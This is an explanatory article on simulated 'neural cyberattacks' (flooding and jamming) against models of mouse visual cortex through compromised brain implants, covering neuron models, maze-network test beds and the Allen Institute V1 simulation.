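# Neural cyberattacks on visual systems under realistic visual stimuli

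## What is a neural cyberattack on vision?

In a neural cyberattack, an attacker uses a compromised brain implant to make chosen neurons fire (stimulation) or to stop them from firing (inhibition). López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2020), in *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling*, introduced the term and described the first two such attacks, modelled on attacks against computer networks. They tested both attacks on a simulated piece of mouse visual cortex, and later studies by overlapping teams have also focused on vision. In the most detailed of these studies, *Neural cyberattacks applied to the vision under realistic visual stimuli*, López Madejska, López Bernal and colleagues (2025) attacked a model of about 230,000 neurons of the mouse's primary visual cortex while it received a flash of light, a film clip or a pattern of moving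 stripes.

### From the eye to V1

Light falls on the retina, the layered sheet at the back of the eye, where rods and cones turn it into signals that pass through other retinal cells to the ganglion cells. The ganglion cells' axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, leave the eye together as the optic nerve. According to StatPearls' *Neuroanatomy, Visual Pathway*, a medical reference article, the two optic nerves meet at the optic chiasm, just behind and above the pituitary stalk. Fibres from the half of each retina nearer the nose cross over there, and the others stay on their own side, so each half of the brain receives the opposite half of the visual field from both eyes.

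Most of these fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The rest go to other centres, including those that narrow the pupil. A second set of fibres, labelled the optic radiations in Kellogg Eye Center's *Visual Pathway*, runs from the LGN to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A diagram in the online textbook Webvision shows V1 at the back of the occipital lobe.

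Each V1 neuron responds only to certain stimuli. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, describes how an experimenter moves dots of light over a grey screen and finds that a neuron reacts only when a dot falls in one small region, its receptive field. In V1 neurons called simple cells, that region has two or three elongated strips. Light in some strips raises the cell's activity and light in others lowers it, so the best stimulus is a moving bar lined up with a strip where light raises activity. Kellogg Eye Center assigns shape and luminance to V1, and colour, texture, depth and movement to nearby visual areas. That division must be rough, since V1 simple cells respond best to a moving bar.

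Areas further along the visual pathway process the spikes they receive from V1, and nothing in a spike shows whether light or an electrode caused it. Brain damage, a cruder disruption, can also alter sight even when both eyes are healthy. StatPearls lists damage to the optic radiations or visual cortex on one side as a cause of losing the opposite half of the visual field.

All of this is human anatomy. The attack simulations concern mice, whose V1 also receives its visual input through the LGN.

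### How a neuron charges, fires and resets

A neuron's membrane potential is the voltage difference between its inside and its surroundings. Gerstner and colleagues put it at about −65 millivolts (mV) when the neuron is at rest. Signals from other neurons arrive across junctions called synapses. Signals at excitatory synapses raise the potential towards zero, and those at inhibitory synapses lower it. If the potential reaches the firing threshold, some 20 to 30 mV above rest, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse of about 100 mV that lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds (ms) and travels down the axon to other neurons. A single excitatory signal raises the potential by only about 1 mV, so 20 to 50 must arrive close together before the neuron fires.

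A neuron's spikes all look alike, so they convey information through their number and timing. The attack studies therefore count spikes and compute a shift percentage, which is the share of spikes whose timing differs from their timing in the same simulation run without an attack.

Simulating hundreds of thousands of neurons calls for a simple rule for each one. The usual starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, whose basic idea Gu, Li and colleagues, in *The Leaky Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neuron Model*, a teaching tutorial, trace to Louis Édouard Lapicque in 1907. The model treats the membrane as a capacitor with a leak. Incoming current charges it, and the charge slowly drains away. In the form given in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the online *Neuronal Dynamics*, the equation is

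τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here u is the membrane potential, u_rest its resting value, I the input current and R the resistance of the leak. The time constant τ equals R times the membrane's capacitance C and is in the range of 10 ms for a typical neuron. The first term on the right pulls the potential back to rest, and the second pushes it away. To this the model adds a rule: when u reaches the threshold, the program notes the time of a spike and sets u at once to a lower value, the reset potential, from which charging begins again. For a steady current switched on at time zero, with the neuron at rest, the potential before the first spike is

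u(t) = u_rest + R · I · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The tutorial by Gu and colleagues supplies typical values: rest and reset both at −75 mV, threshold at −55 mV, τ of 10 ms and a leak equivalent to R = 100 megaohms. If the neuron receives a steady 300 picoamperes, R · I is 30 mV, and the potential would level off at −75 + 30 = −45 mV without a threshold. It rises to −63.2 mV after 5 ms and −56.0 mV after 10 ms, then reaches the threshold at 11.0 ms (10 times the natural logarithm of 3). The neuron fires and its potential drops to −75 mV, where it stays for a refractory period of 2 ms, during which the neuron cannot fire. The potential then starts rising again, so the neuron fires every 13 ms, or about 77 times a second. With half the current, the potential levels off at −60 mV, where the leak exactly balances the input, and the neuron never fires.

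An attacker could change when a neuron spikes by setting u directly. Raising u to −55 mV at 5 ms produces a spike 6 ms early. Because the input is steady, every later spike also comes 6 ms early, for example at 18 ms instead of 24 ms. Holding u at −75 mV prevents spikes for as long as the hold lasts. The two attacks in the 2025 study apply these changes to many neurons at once. Neuronal Flooding raises u, and Neuronal Jamming holds it down.

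The model ignores the shape of the spike and adds inputs linearly. Gu and colleagues note that near the threshold, its potential changes much more slowly than a real neuron's. López Madejska and her co-authors used a more elaborate, related model.

### Interfaces that record and interfaces that stimulate

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects a brain directly to a machine. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity*, a later article from the group behind the 2020 paper, defines BCIs as bidirectional, able both to read neural activity and to change it. Many devices called BCIs do only one of these. An electroencephalography (EEG) headset picks up brain signals through the scalp and sends nothing back. Implanted recording electrodes have let impaired patients control prosthetic limbs. Deep brain stimulation implants instead deliver electrical pulses to treat conditions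 such as Parkinson's disease. Many implants do both, using the recording to choose the best moment to stimulate.

The security risk depends greatly on whether a device records brain activity or stimulates it. Someone who breaks into a recording device can steal or corrupt information. In a 2012 experiment that López Madejska and colleagues cite, Martinovic and others showed selected pictures to people wearing EEG headsets and used their brain responses to infer information about their bank cards, passwords and homes. The wearers saw the pictures normally. Someone who breaks into a stimulating device can alter the brain activity itself.

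Implants can also be more precise because they can sit right beside the cells. Stimulation from outside the skull covers larger regions of the brain, as *Neuronal Jamming Cyberattack over Invasive BCI Affecting the Resolution of Tasks* (2021) points out. The 2020 paper was motivated by designs meant to reach single neurons, including Neuralink's, which threads fine electrodes into the cortex, and a proposed network of tiny implants that would use light to switch genetically engineered neurons on or off. López Bernal and colleagues described these technologies at the time as early-stage and not yet commercial. According to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a security review, implanted devices may lend themselves more to attacks that aim to damage brain tissue than to attacks that modulate thought.

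### What the attacker already controls

Published work on neural cyberattacks assumes that the attacker has already gained access. López Madejska and colleagues describe an attacker who has "already taken control over an invasive neurostimulation BCI with single-neuron resolution". This means that the victim has an implant that can stimulate as well as record, and that the implant carries out the attacker's commands and can act on each target neuron separately. For jamming, the implant must also be able to keep a neuron from firing, which is a different ability from making it fire.

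The assumption is a strong one because so many neurons are involved. The 2025 study attacked either 57,731 or 115,462 neurons, a quarter or a half of its model, picked at random across all six layers of the cortex. The attack code wrote a new membrane potential directly into each neuron. In real tissue, producing the single early spike in the worked example would require delivering a brief pulse of about 0.8 picocoulombs of charge into that one cell. Keeping the cell at its reset potential would require cancelling every input as it arrived. An electrode in the tissue between cells cannot control individual cells that precisely.

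An attacker needs little knowledge of the brain to carry out a flooding attack. López Bernal and colleagues observe that the attacker only has to decide which neurons to stimulate and when, regardless of their current state. The group later catalogued eight attacks, including flooding, and some of the others require the attacker to record the neurons first.

So the simulations examine how cortical activity would change if somebody had this degree of control. The 2020 paper describes weak points in the proposed implants, such as the Bluetooth link between a phone and Neuralink's external unit, but its stated aim there is to justify the attack scenario, not to find flaws in actual devices. About a page later, the paper treats the feasibility of stimulating single neurons this way as demonstrated, which is more than a review of published designs can support.

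### Attacking the image instead

Another way to attack a visual system is to change the input its neurons receive instead of the neurons themselves. An adversarial image is one deliberately made or altered so that a vision system misinterprets it. The target is usually an artificial neural network, a computer program trained on examples to recognise what is in a picture.

A woman with a stimulating implant in her V1 is looking at a stop sign at a junction. A car's camera is filming the same sign and sending the images to a network trained to recognise signs.

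An image attacker alters the sign, perhaps with a few carefully designed stickers, or alters the picture file after the camera has taken it. The camera and the network then run as their makers intended, but the network may still misidentify the sign. The woman also sees the stickers, and her retina, LGN and V1 respond normally to a sign with stickers on it. Only experiments can show whether a pattern that fools the car would also mislead her.

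A neural attacker leaves the sign unchanged. Light from it reaches the woman's retina as usual, and her optic nerve and LGN carry the normal signal to V1. There, the implant forces some neurons to fire or keeps them from firing, so the activity that V1 passes on no longer matches the scene. The car still reads the sign correctly. To attack the car in the same way, an attacker would have to change values inside its network while it processed an unaltered image.

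Anyone who walks past can notice stickers on a sign, and the woman can look away from them. But nobody standing beside her could see a neural attack, and closing her eyes would not stop it, since the implant does not depend on light. However, a neural attack threatens only people who have a suitable implant, while everyone who comes down the road is exposed to a doctored sign.

The woman at the junction is a more hypothetical example than the car, because every test of a neural cyberattack that López Madejska and colleagues review, and their own as well, used a computer simulation, with no animal, patient or implant. They add that brain-anatomy experts at the University of Murcia validated their experiments. Such a review can establish that experts find the set-up plausible, but it doesn't provide measurements from living tissue.

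"Neural" in "neural cyberattack" refers to biological neurons, even when they are simulated. In computer security, "attack on a neural network" more often means an attack on an artificial network, commonly through its input image. The two are especially easy to confuse in the early simulations, because the researchers took the wiring of their simulated brain cells from an artificial network they had trained to get a mouse out of a maze.

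## How do the proposed attacks work, and what did the first small simulations show?

Flooding and jamming each use a short rule to overwrite the membrane potentials of chosen neurons. Both were first tested on simulated neurons with wiring taken from a maze-solving network.

### The rules for flooding and jamming

Call the set of chosen neurons A, the membrane potential of any one of them v, and the moment the attack starts t₀. Flooding, as López Bernal and colleagues defined it, happens once:

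at t = t₀, for every neuron in A: v ← v + Δv

The arrow means that the simulator replaces the old value of v with the new one, and Δv is a fixed voltage step. All the targets receive the step at the same instant, and the simulation then continues without further interference. A neuron pushed past its threshold fires at once, while one still below it fires a little earlier than it would have. In later experiments, the group also set v directly to the threshold, so every target was certain to fire.

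Jamming lasts for a period T. *Neuronal Jamming Cyberattack over Invasive BCI Affecting the Resolution of Tasks* gives the rule as

for t₀ ≤ t < t₀ + T, for every neuron in A: v ← v_min

where v_min is the lowest voltage that the neuron model allows, −65 mV in the maze simulations. The simulator repeats the replacement at every time step, which wipes out whatever charge a neuron has gathered since the step before. When T ends, all the jammed neurons begin charging from the same voltage at the same moment, so they tend to fire together. In a demonstration run in *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity*, neurons jammed until 60 ms fired as a late group afterwards, and they were late again in the next round of spikes.

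In his doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, López Bernal (2022) uses "spontaneous signalling" to mean all activity without an attack, including responses to a stimulus.

### The other six attacks

The table describes the other six attacks in the group's 2023 catalogue, as the group implemented them.

| Attack | What it does to the neurons | When | How many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
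| Scanning | Raises the voltage of each neuron in turn, without repeats | A long series of instants | One at a time |
| Selective forwarding | Lowers the voltage of each neuron in turn | A series of instants within a window | One at a time |
| Spoofing | Records the voltages of some neurons and imposes the same pattern on others | A recording window, then a replay window | A chosen group |
| Sybil | Turns a low voltage into a high one and a high one into a low one | One instant | A random group |
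| Sinkhole | Raises the voltage of the early neurons that feed one deeper neuron | One instant | The inputs of that neuron |
| Nonce | Raises, lowers or leaves each voltage at random | Repeated instants, with a fresh draw each time | A random group |

Some of the six attacks are similar in practice. The Sybil attack replaces a neuron's voltage v with v_max + v_min − v, where v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest voltages in the model. If voltages run from −65 to 30 mV, a neuron at −60 mV jumps to 25 mV, close to firing. Neurons spend most of their time at low voltages, so a Sybil attack mainly stimulates them, and its demonstration run looked much like flooding. Selective forwarding is meant to exploit the attacker's knowledge of the path a signal takes through the brain, but the simulated version went through the neurons in the same order as scanning and barely disturbed their activity.

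### A maze solver as a test bed

Researchers need to specify how neurons are connected before they can simulate an attack on them. In 2020, López Bernal and colleagues considered the precise connections of the cortex an open problem, so they copied the connections of a convolutional network, an artificial neural network that slides small pattern detectors called filters across its input.

The task was to guide a mouse to the exit of a maze on a 7×7 grid. The network received the whole grid as numbers: 1 for an open cell, 0 for an obstacle and 0.5 for the mouse's position. The first layer applies eight 3×3 filters at 25 positions each, which gives 200 units. The second layer applies eight more filters to that result and has 72 units. The last layer has 4 units, one for each direction the mouse can move, and the mouse moves in the direction with the highest score. The network learned by reinforcement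 learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, until it could find the exit from any cell. The best route covers 27 cells, or 26 steps.

The researchers then built a second network of 276 simulated brain cells with the same layers and connections. In an artificial network, a weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. They rescaled these weights to between 5 and 10 mV and used them as the jump in voltage that a neuron receives when a neuron connected to it fires. Each cell follows a model that Izhikevich published in 2003. With v for the membrane potential and w for a recovery variable that slows the neuron after it fires, the model is

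v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − w + I

w′ = 0.02 · (0.2v − w)

When v reaches 30 mV, the simulator records a spike, resets v to −65 mV and adds 8 to w. A neuron with these settings fires a quick burst and then settles to a steady rate. The 2020 and 2021 papers print a plus sign before the recovery variable, w, which is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus sign, w would speed the neuron up after each spike, but the papers' parameter lists describe it as negative feedback.

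The input current I represents what the mouse sees. The mouse sees the 3×3 block of cells around it, and the neurons linked to those cells receive a current of 15. All other neurons receive 10, which still keeps them firing. This encoding of the maze is very coarse. When the mouse is at cell 13, in the centre of the grid, the visible cells are linked to all 200 first-layer neurons, so every neuron in that layer receives the same input.

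The biological simulation lasts 27 seconds, one for each cell of the best route. The mouse moves to the next cell every second regardless of what the neurons do, so the simulation can show that an attack changes their spikes but not that it makes the mouse get lost.

### Why flooding lowered the spike count

In the 2020 experiments, López Bernal and colleagues flooded between 5 and 105 first-layer neurons 50 ms into each run. They tried voltage steps of 20, 40 and 60 mV and ran each combination ten times, each time with a different random choice of neurons.

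When one attack flooded 105 neurons, 110 spikes occurred within a single 0.1 ms time step. After that burst, flooding generally reduced the number of spikes, and the reduction grew over the run. In the last second, the network produced about 700 fewer spikes than it did without an attack. When half of the first layer was flooded, neurons fired about 60 fewer spikes each, on average, over the whole run. The size of the voltage step made little difference.

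Nearly all the lost spikes came from neurons that had not been attacked. In the last second, the average first-layer neuron lost less than one spike, while second-layer neurons lost up to about 8 and the four output neurons lost between 10 and 25. Seventy-two second-layer neurons losing 8 spikes each would account for 576 of the 700 lost spikes.

The researchers attribute this to timing. Without an attack, many first-layer neurons fire together, and their combined signals quickly push second-layer neurons over the threshold. Flooding makes the targeted neurons fire earlier than the rest, and first-layer neurons have no connections to each other that could resynchronize them. Their signals then arrive more spread out, so the second layer takes longer to reach its threshold. The effect grows because the input current changes each time the mouse moves, which scatters the spikes further.

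Scanning the network had a similar effect but took longer. The researchers gave each of the 200 first-layer neurons one voltage step in turn, 134 ms apart, so the attack lasted the whole simulation. Scanning reduced the average neuron's spike count by up to about 70, slightly more than the strongest flooding attack did. The shift percentage rose from about 58% with 5 mV steps to about 68% with 20 mV steps, then levelled off. This may explain why flooding with 20, 40 or 60 mV had much the same effect. A 20 mV step is probably enough to make most neurons fire, and a larger step has no further effect on a neuron that has fired.

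The scanning runs also show that extra stimulation does not always lower the spike count, even in this network. In the last second, steps of up to 15 mV slightly raised the number of first-layer spikes, and a step of 5 mV made the output neurons fire more. López Bernal and colleagues ran scanning only once per voltage, so small differences between neighbouring voltages deserve little weight. They also say their results depend heavily on the wiring and the neuron model.

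### Jamming and the lost mouse

The jamming experiments appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Computers & Security* in 2022. In the biological simulation, the researchers jammed between 5 and 105 first-layer neurons, starting at the first cell of the route and continuing for between 1 and all 27 cells. In the most damaging setting, the mean spike count fell by about 5,000. Part of any such loss is expected because jammed neurons cannot fire. Jamming up to 35 neurons also spread the spikes over more time steps than in the unattacked run, while jamming many more left fewer time steps with any spikes.

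To test whether the mouse would still reach the exit, the researchers used the original artificial network, which chooses the mouse's moves. They jammed units by setting their outputs to −1, which they describe as removing the units' relevance. At first, they restored the network after the attack. The mouse moved erratically during the attack but always reached the exit once the network was restored.

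They then kept the attack on throughout. The number of steps rose with the number of jammed units up to about 15, then stayed constant. *Neuronal Jamming Cyberattack* concludes that attacking up to 20 units, about 7% of the network, is enough to keep the mouse from completing the maze. The attack left no lasting damage when it stopped.

For flooding, the researchers raised the outputs of the chosen units by 15 to 90% when the mouse reached a given cell. The number of steps increased from the usual 26, and the success rate fell almost exactly in proportion. Attacks after cell 20 did less harm because the mouse was already close to the exit. The altered network stayed in use until the end of each run, whereas flooding in the biological simulation lasts only an instant. The maze result therefore comes from a permanent change to the network that the biological simulation does not include.

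To connect the two networks, the researchers correlated the number of spikes in the biological network with the number of steps the mouse took in the maze. Across the flooding experiments the correlation was −0.82, meaning that the mouse tended to take more steps in settings with fewer spikes. The researchers take this to suggest that attacks on a mouse's brain could affect its decisions as well as its neural activity.

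The correlation gives little support to that idea, because the researchers chose the same attack settings for both networks. Attacking more neurons lowers the spike count in the biological network (a correlation of −0.66) and raises the step count in the other (0.65). Attacking later reduces the damage in both (0.53 for spikes and −0.42 for steps). If these effects are linear, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.65 between spikes and steps, even if the biological network's activity is unrelated to navigation. The nonlinear effect of attack position could account for some of the rest. For jamming, the number of attacked neurons correlates almost perfectly with the spike count (−0.99), so the reported correlation of −0.66 between spikes and steps shows little more than that jamming more units makes the maze harder.

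### Eight attacks on one network

The 2023 comparison ran all eight attacks on the same 276 simulated neurons and measured how many spikes each removed. During the first five seconds, nonce removed almost 12% and jamming almost 5%. During the last five seconds, scanning removed about 9% and nonce about 8%. *Eight Reasons* therefore names nonce and jamming as the most damaging in the short term, and scanning and nonce in the long term.

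The ranking partly reflects how long each attack lasts and how many neurons it reaches. At the pace of the 2020 experiments, scanning would have reached only 37 of the 200 first-layer neurons after five seconds, so it could hardly have led the short-term ranking. Each time nonce is applied, it acts at random on each first-layer neuron, with a 20% chance of stimulating it, a 20% chance of inhibiting it and a 60% chance of leaving it alone. Nonce also has the weakest statistical support, because the group ran it only once, compared with ten times each for flooding, jamming and Sybil. The group reasoned that nonce's randomness would make runs hard to compare, but that randomness means it needs more runs than the others.

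*Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* justifies counting spikes by linking changes in neural firing to disease. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and epilepsy involve overexcitable neurons, so an attack like flooding might recreate or worsen them, while jamming might recreate Alzheimer's disease. The suggestion about flooding fits poorly with the group's maze results, in which flooding reduced the network's firing. The article calls for tests on realistic wiring and in living animals.

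### Can a trained network stand in for cortex?

López Bernal and colleagues justify using the maze network by pointing to similarities between convolutional networks and the visual system. They cite Kuzovkin and others, who compared such networks with electrical activity in human visual cortex and found that early layers best explained signals from early visual areas, and deeper layers explained signals from later ones. Both systems seem to move from simple features to abstract ones.

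That evidence compares network layers with successive areas of the brain, but the maze simulation assigns its three layers to layers 2/3, 5 and 6 of a single area, V1. That a network's second layer resembles a later visual area gives no reason to expect it to resemble a deeper layer of V1. The evidence is also about which stimuli make units respond, while the effects of a simulated attack depend on how the neurons are connected.

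Copying the trained network's weights into the simulation also removed much of what the network had learned. Trained networks normally use negative weights, which let one unit suppress another, but rescaling every weight to between 5 and 10 mV turns any negative weight into an excitatory connection. All 276 simulated neurons are excitatory, whereas real cortex also has inhibitory neurons that limit activity. Each signal adds 5 to 10 mV, compared with about 1 mV in a real neuron, so a few signals can make a simulated cell fire. This makes the cells unusually sensitive to whether their inputs arrive together, and the explanation for flooding's effect depends on that sensitivity.

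*The role of hub neurons in modulating cortical dynamics* suggests that a network's wiring could matter a lot. It simulated removing neurons from a detailed model of rodent cortex with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. Removing hubs, which are neurons connected to many of their neighbours, strongly affected the network's structure, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. The flooding and jamming experiments targeted neurons at random. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because permanently removing a neuron is different from forcing one early spike, and a network's structure is different from its activity. But together they give a reason to doubt that the damage from random attacks in the maze network would carry over to cortex.

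The layout of the maze network also happens to create hubs. A first-layer neuron at the centre of the 5×5 grid feeds all 72 second-layer neurons, while one in a corner feeds only 8. Attacking the central neurons would presumably do more harm per neuron than the random attacks did.

López Bernal and colleagues acknowledge that a convolutional network cannot match the complexity of a real brain's connections, and write that they used one only to obtain a simple layout. The network works as a common test bed for comparing attacks, but it cannot show how large the effects would be in V1, or even whether flooding would raise or lower the spike count there.

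### 450 neurons from layer 4

The next study, *Impact of Neural Cyberattacks on a Realistic Neuronal Topology* (López Madejska et al., 2024), replaced the maze network with wiring based on real cortex. It drew on a published reconstruction of layer 4 of mouse V1, which has about 45,000 excitatory and inhibitory neurons. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers used a 450-neuron version supplied by the reconstruction's creators. The input was a fixed set of spikes like those the LGN sends to V1, so the signals were realistic but did not represent a changing scene.

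According to a 2025 summary by López Madejska and colleagues, all the flooding attacks took place at 10 ms. One set of experiments used voltage steps of 5, 10, 20 and 30 mV, then set the neurons directly to their threshold. The threshold setting did the most damage because it guarantees a spike from every target. Another set used a single voltage and targeted 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 or all 450 neurons. The network produced more spikes as more neurons were flooded. The researchers also jammed the same numbers of neurons from 1,000 to 1,500 ms, and the spike count fell as the number of targets rose.

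Unlike the maze network, this one returned to its unattacked pattern of activity, about 500 ms after flooding and about 600 ms after jamming, although the 2025 paper elsewhere describes the jamming effect as still active after 600 ms. The researchers regard recovery as consistent with evidence from neuroscience. It is likely due to the layer-4 network's input. The same LGN spikes arrive at the same times with or without an attack and can gradually pull the neurons back to their usual timing, whereas the steady current in the maze simulation cannot correct a spike that comes early. Inhibitory neurons may also help by damping extra activity.

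Flooding lowered the spike count in the maze network and raised it in the layer 4 network. The 2025 paper lists the 2022 jamming study among those in which flooding raised the count, but the 2021 preprint of that study repeatedly reports a reduction. The difference therefore seems to be between the two networks, not between earlier and later experiments on the same network.

None of the studies tests why, but their designs suggest an explanation. In the maze network, a first-layer neuron already fires about 24 times a second, so forcing it to fire mostly makes a spike happen earlier than it otherwise would. The lasting effect is a loss of coordination, which reduces spiking in the deeper layers over the next 27 seconds. A layer-4 neuron fires only when it receives enough input, so a forced spike is an extra one if the neuron would otherwise have stayed silent. The network then recovers before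 any later shortfall in spikes can grow much. Driving the maze network with LGN spikes instead of a steady current would help separate the effect of the input from that of the wiring.

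## How do you simulate a visual cortex that is watching something?

The 450-neuron network received one fixed set of input spikes, which did not represent a changing picture. To study attacks during a flash or a film, López Madejska and colleagues needed a larger piece of cortex and a way to turn pictures into spikes. They took both from a model of mouse V1 that researchers at the Allen Institute for Brain Science had built and released publicly. *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models* (Billeh, Cai and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2020) describes the model.

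### A cylinder of cortex

The model covers a cylinder of V1 with a radius of 845 micrometres, running through all six layers. It contains 230,924 neurons, according to *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations*, a later study that uses the same network. The cylinder covers about 2.2 square millimetres of cortical surface. That is a good part of a mouse's V1, which measures only a few square millimetres in total, although López Madejska and her co-authors call it a small portion and list this among their study's limitations.

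The Allen Institute for Brain Science's *About the model* lists 17 classes of cell. Layer 2/3 (anatomists usually treat layers 2 and 3 as one) and layers 4, 5 and 6 each have one excitatory class and three inhibitory ones, named Pvalb, Sst and Htr3a after genes that mark them. Layer 1 has one inhibitory class. The classes contain more than 100 different neuron models, so two cells of the same class can charge and fire differently. The maze simulation, by contrast, used one neuron model for all its cells.

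The institute built the network in two versions with identical wiring. In the detailed version, the neurons in a central core with a radius of 400 micrometres have branches, each divided into many electrical compartments. Simpler neurons surround the core to keep the edge of the model from distorting the core's activity. In the other version, every neuron is a single point with one membrane potential.

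López Madejska and colleagues chose the point version because it needs far less computing power, and they argue that it is detailed enough to show what an attack does. The point version also makes the attacks simpler than they would be in tissue. A point neuron has only one voltage, so the attack code can overwrite the state of the whole membrane in one step. In a branching neuron, the voltage differs from place to place, and if an attacker changed it at the cell body, the branches would pull it back.

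### Currents that follow a spike

Each point neuron follows a generalized leaky integrate-and-fire (GLIF) model. (The 2025 study expands the G as "gated", apparently by mistake.) The membrane charges, leaks and resets as in the basic model. *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* explains that GLIF equations describe slow voltage changes below the threshold, and a reset rule replaces the fast rise and fall of the spike.

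*Spike frequency adaptation*, a review, describes five levels of GLIF model, beginning with the plain leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The higher levels add combinations of three features: a more realistic reset, currents that linger after a spike, and a threshold that moves with the neuron's recent activity. In its simulations of Billeh's network, *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* uses the third level, which has two after-spike currents and a refractory period. In the notation of the basic equation, this becomes

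τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · (I + I₁ + I₂)

dI₁/dt = −k₁ · I₁ and dI₂/dt = −k₂ · I₂

When the neuron fires, u returns to its reset value and each after-spike current jumps by a fixed amount. The currents then decay at the rates k₁ and k₂. A negative current delays the next spike, and a positive one makes it earlier.

The neuron from the teaching tutorial shows how much this can matter. With a steady input of 300 picoamperes, it took 11 ms to charge from reset to threshold. Suppose each spike also leaves a current that is −60 picoamperes at the end of the refractory period and fades with a time constant of 50 ms. (Both numbers are invented for the example.) The neuron then takes about 16 ms to reach threshold. The gap after the next spike is longer still, because the new current adds to what remains of the old one.

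After-spike currents give each neuron a short history that the attack code does not overwrite. A spike forced by flooding triggers these currents just as an ordinary spike would, so in a neuron with negative currents it also delays the next spike. A jammed neuron cannot fire, so it generates no new after-spike currents while the old ones fade. When the jamming ends, a neuron with negative currents starts charging with less current opposing it than usual, which probably strengthens the volley of spikes that neurons then fire together.

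### Turning a film into spikes

A set of filters stands in for the retina and the LGN. Each filter represents one LGN cell and covers a small patch of the picture. In simplified form, it computes the cell's firing rate r from the brightness L of the picture, measured relative to grey:

r(t) = r₀ + Σ K(x, y, s) · L(x, y, t − s)

The sum covers all points (x, y) in the patch and a short stretch of the past, where s is how long ago the light arrived. K is the filter's weight for light at that place and delay, and r₀ is the cell's rate when the screen is grey. If the result is negative, the rate is zero. A cell with positive weights in the middle of its patch fires more when that spot gets brighter, and one with negative weights there fires more when it gets darker. If the weights for recent and older light have opposite signs, the cell responds mainly to change.

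The program then draws spikes at random at the computed rate, so two draws for the same film give different lists of spikes. At 40 spikes a second, for instance, the chance of a spike in any 0.25 ms is 1%. Billeh and colleagues supply ten such lists, called trials, for the flash, ten for the film and ten for each of eight orientations of the moving stripes.

A second input represents the rest of the brain. It consists of independent random spikes arriving at an average rate of 1,000 a second. There are 100 trials of this background activity, one for each trial of visual input.

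Both inputs are files that exist before the simulation starts, so activity in the simulated V1 cannot change them. In a living mouse, V1 sends signals back to the LGN and exchanges signals with other visual areas, and a mouse that suddenly sees something strange may move its eyes. An attack on the model cannot change the input in these ways, so here too the unchanged input probably helps the network recover.

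### How well does the model match a mouse?

Billeh and colleagues assembled the wiring from published anatomy and large experimental surveys, then adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from awake mice. They made this comparison mainly with moving stripes, called drifting gratings, because many V1 neurons respond more strongly to stripes drifting one way than the other. A common index of this preference is the difference between the two firing rates divided by their sum. A neuron that fires 9 times a second for upward movement and 3 times for downward movement scores (9 − 3)/(9 + 3) = 0.5.

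The fitted network produced roughly realistic firing rates and preferences, and its two versions had similar distributions of firing rates. That similarity is the better argument for using point neurons in the attack study, although the comparison did not include attacks. A network that behaves normally under normal input may still respond incorrectly when half its neurons fire at the same instant, because it was not fitted to such activity.

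The match was also better for some cell classes than for others. It compared the distributions of how often the cells in a class fire and how selective they are, and did not require the model to reproduce the exact times of a real mouse's spikes. This is probably the most important gap for the attack study, because one of its two measures depends entirely on spike times, in steps of 0.25 ms, and spike timing is the aspect of the model that the recordings support least.

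### The three stimuli

Each simulation runs for 3,000 ms in 12,000 steps of 0.25 ms. López Madejska and colleagues used three black-and-white stimuli from the model's files.

The flash stimulus begins with 500 ms of grey screen. The screen then turns white for 250 ms, grey for 1,000 ms, black for 250 ms and grey again for 500 ms. These periods add up to 2,500 ms, but the run lasts 3,000 ms. The study's description doesn't cover the last 500 ms, when the screen probably stays grey.

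The film stimulus also starts with 500 ms of grey. The remaining 2,500 ms come from a 120-second clip of the opening of Orson Welles's 1958 thriller *Touch of Evil*. They are scenes 41, 42 and 43 in the study's numbering, each one second long, with the last cut off halfway. The film opens with a long unbroken shot, so these "scenes" are presumably successive seconds of it.

The grating stimulus is 500 ms of grey followed by 2,500 ms of horizontal black and white stripes. The stripes drift at 2 Hz, so any point they cross goes through a full cycle of light and dark twice a second. The researchers chose this orientation and speed because Billeh's team had used them as a reference.

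### When and where the attacks strike

To carry out the attacks, López Madejska and colleagues changed the source code of NEST, the program that runs the simulation. The Brain Modeling Toolkit, a companion program from the Allen Institute, builds the network and passes it to NEST. The altered program reads three small text files that specify which attack to run, when to start it, how many neurons to target and what voltage to use. The team has published its code and data.

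The version of Flooding used here sets each target neuron to its threshold in a single simulation step. Jamming lasts 100 ms, or 400 steps. Each run contains one attack, at one of three moments that the team chose by looking at the unattacked activity, for example to catch the burst of spikes when the film starts or the quieter period after it.

| Stimulus | On the screen | Flooding at | Jamming during | Spikes without an attack, in the 100 ms around it |
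|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | White | 625 ms | 600–700 ms | about 101,200 |
| Flash | Grey | 1,300 ms | 1,300–1,400 ms | about 12,500 |
| Flash | Black | 1,875 ms | 1,800–1,900 ms | about 83,600 |
| Film | Grey, before the film | 450 ms | 400–500 ms | about 15,700 |
| Film | Start of the film | 550 ms | 500–600 ms | about 71,600 |
| Film | Middle of the film | 1,600 ms | 1,600–1,700 ms | about 12,400 |
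| Gratings | Grey, before the stripes | 450 ms | 400–500 ms | about 10,700 |
| Gratings | Start of the stripes | 600 ms | 600–700 ms | about 58,900 |
| Gratings | Middle of the stripes | 1,600 ms | 1,600–1,700 ms | about 48,200 |

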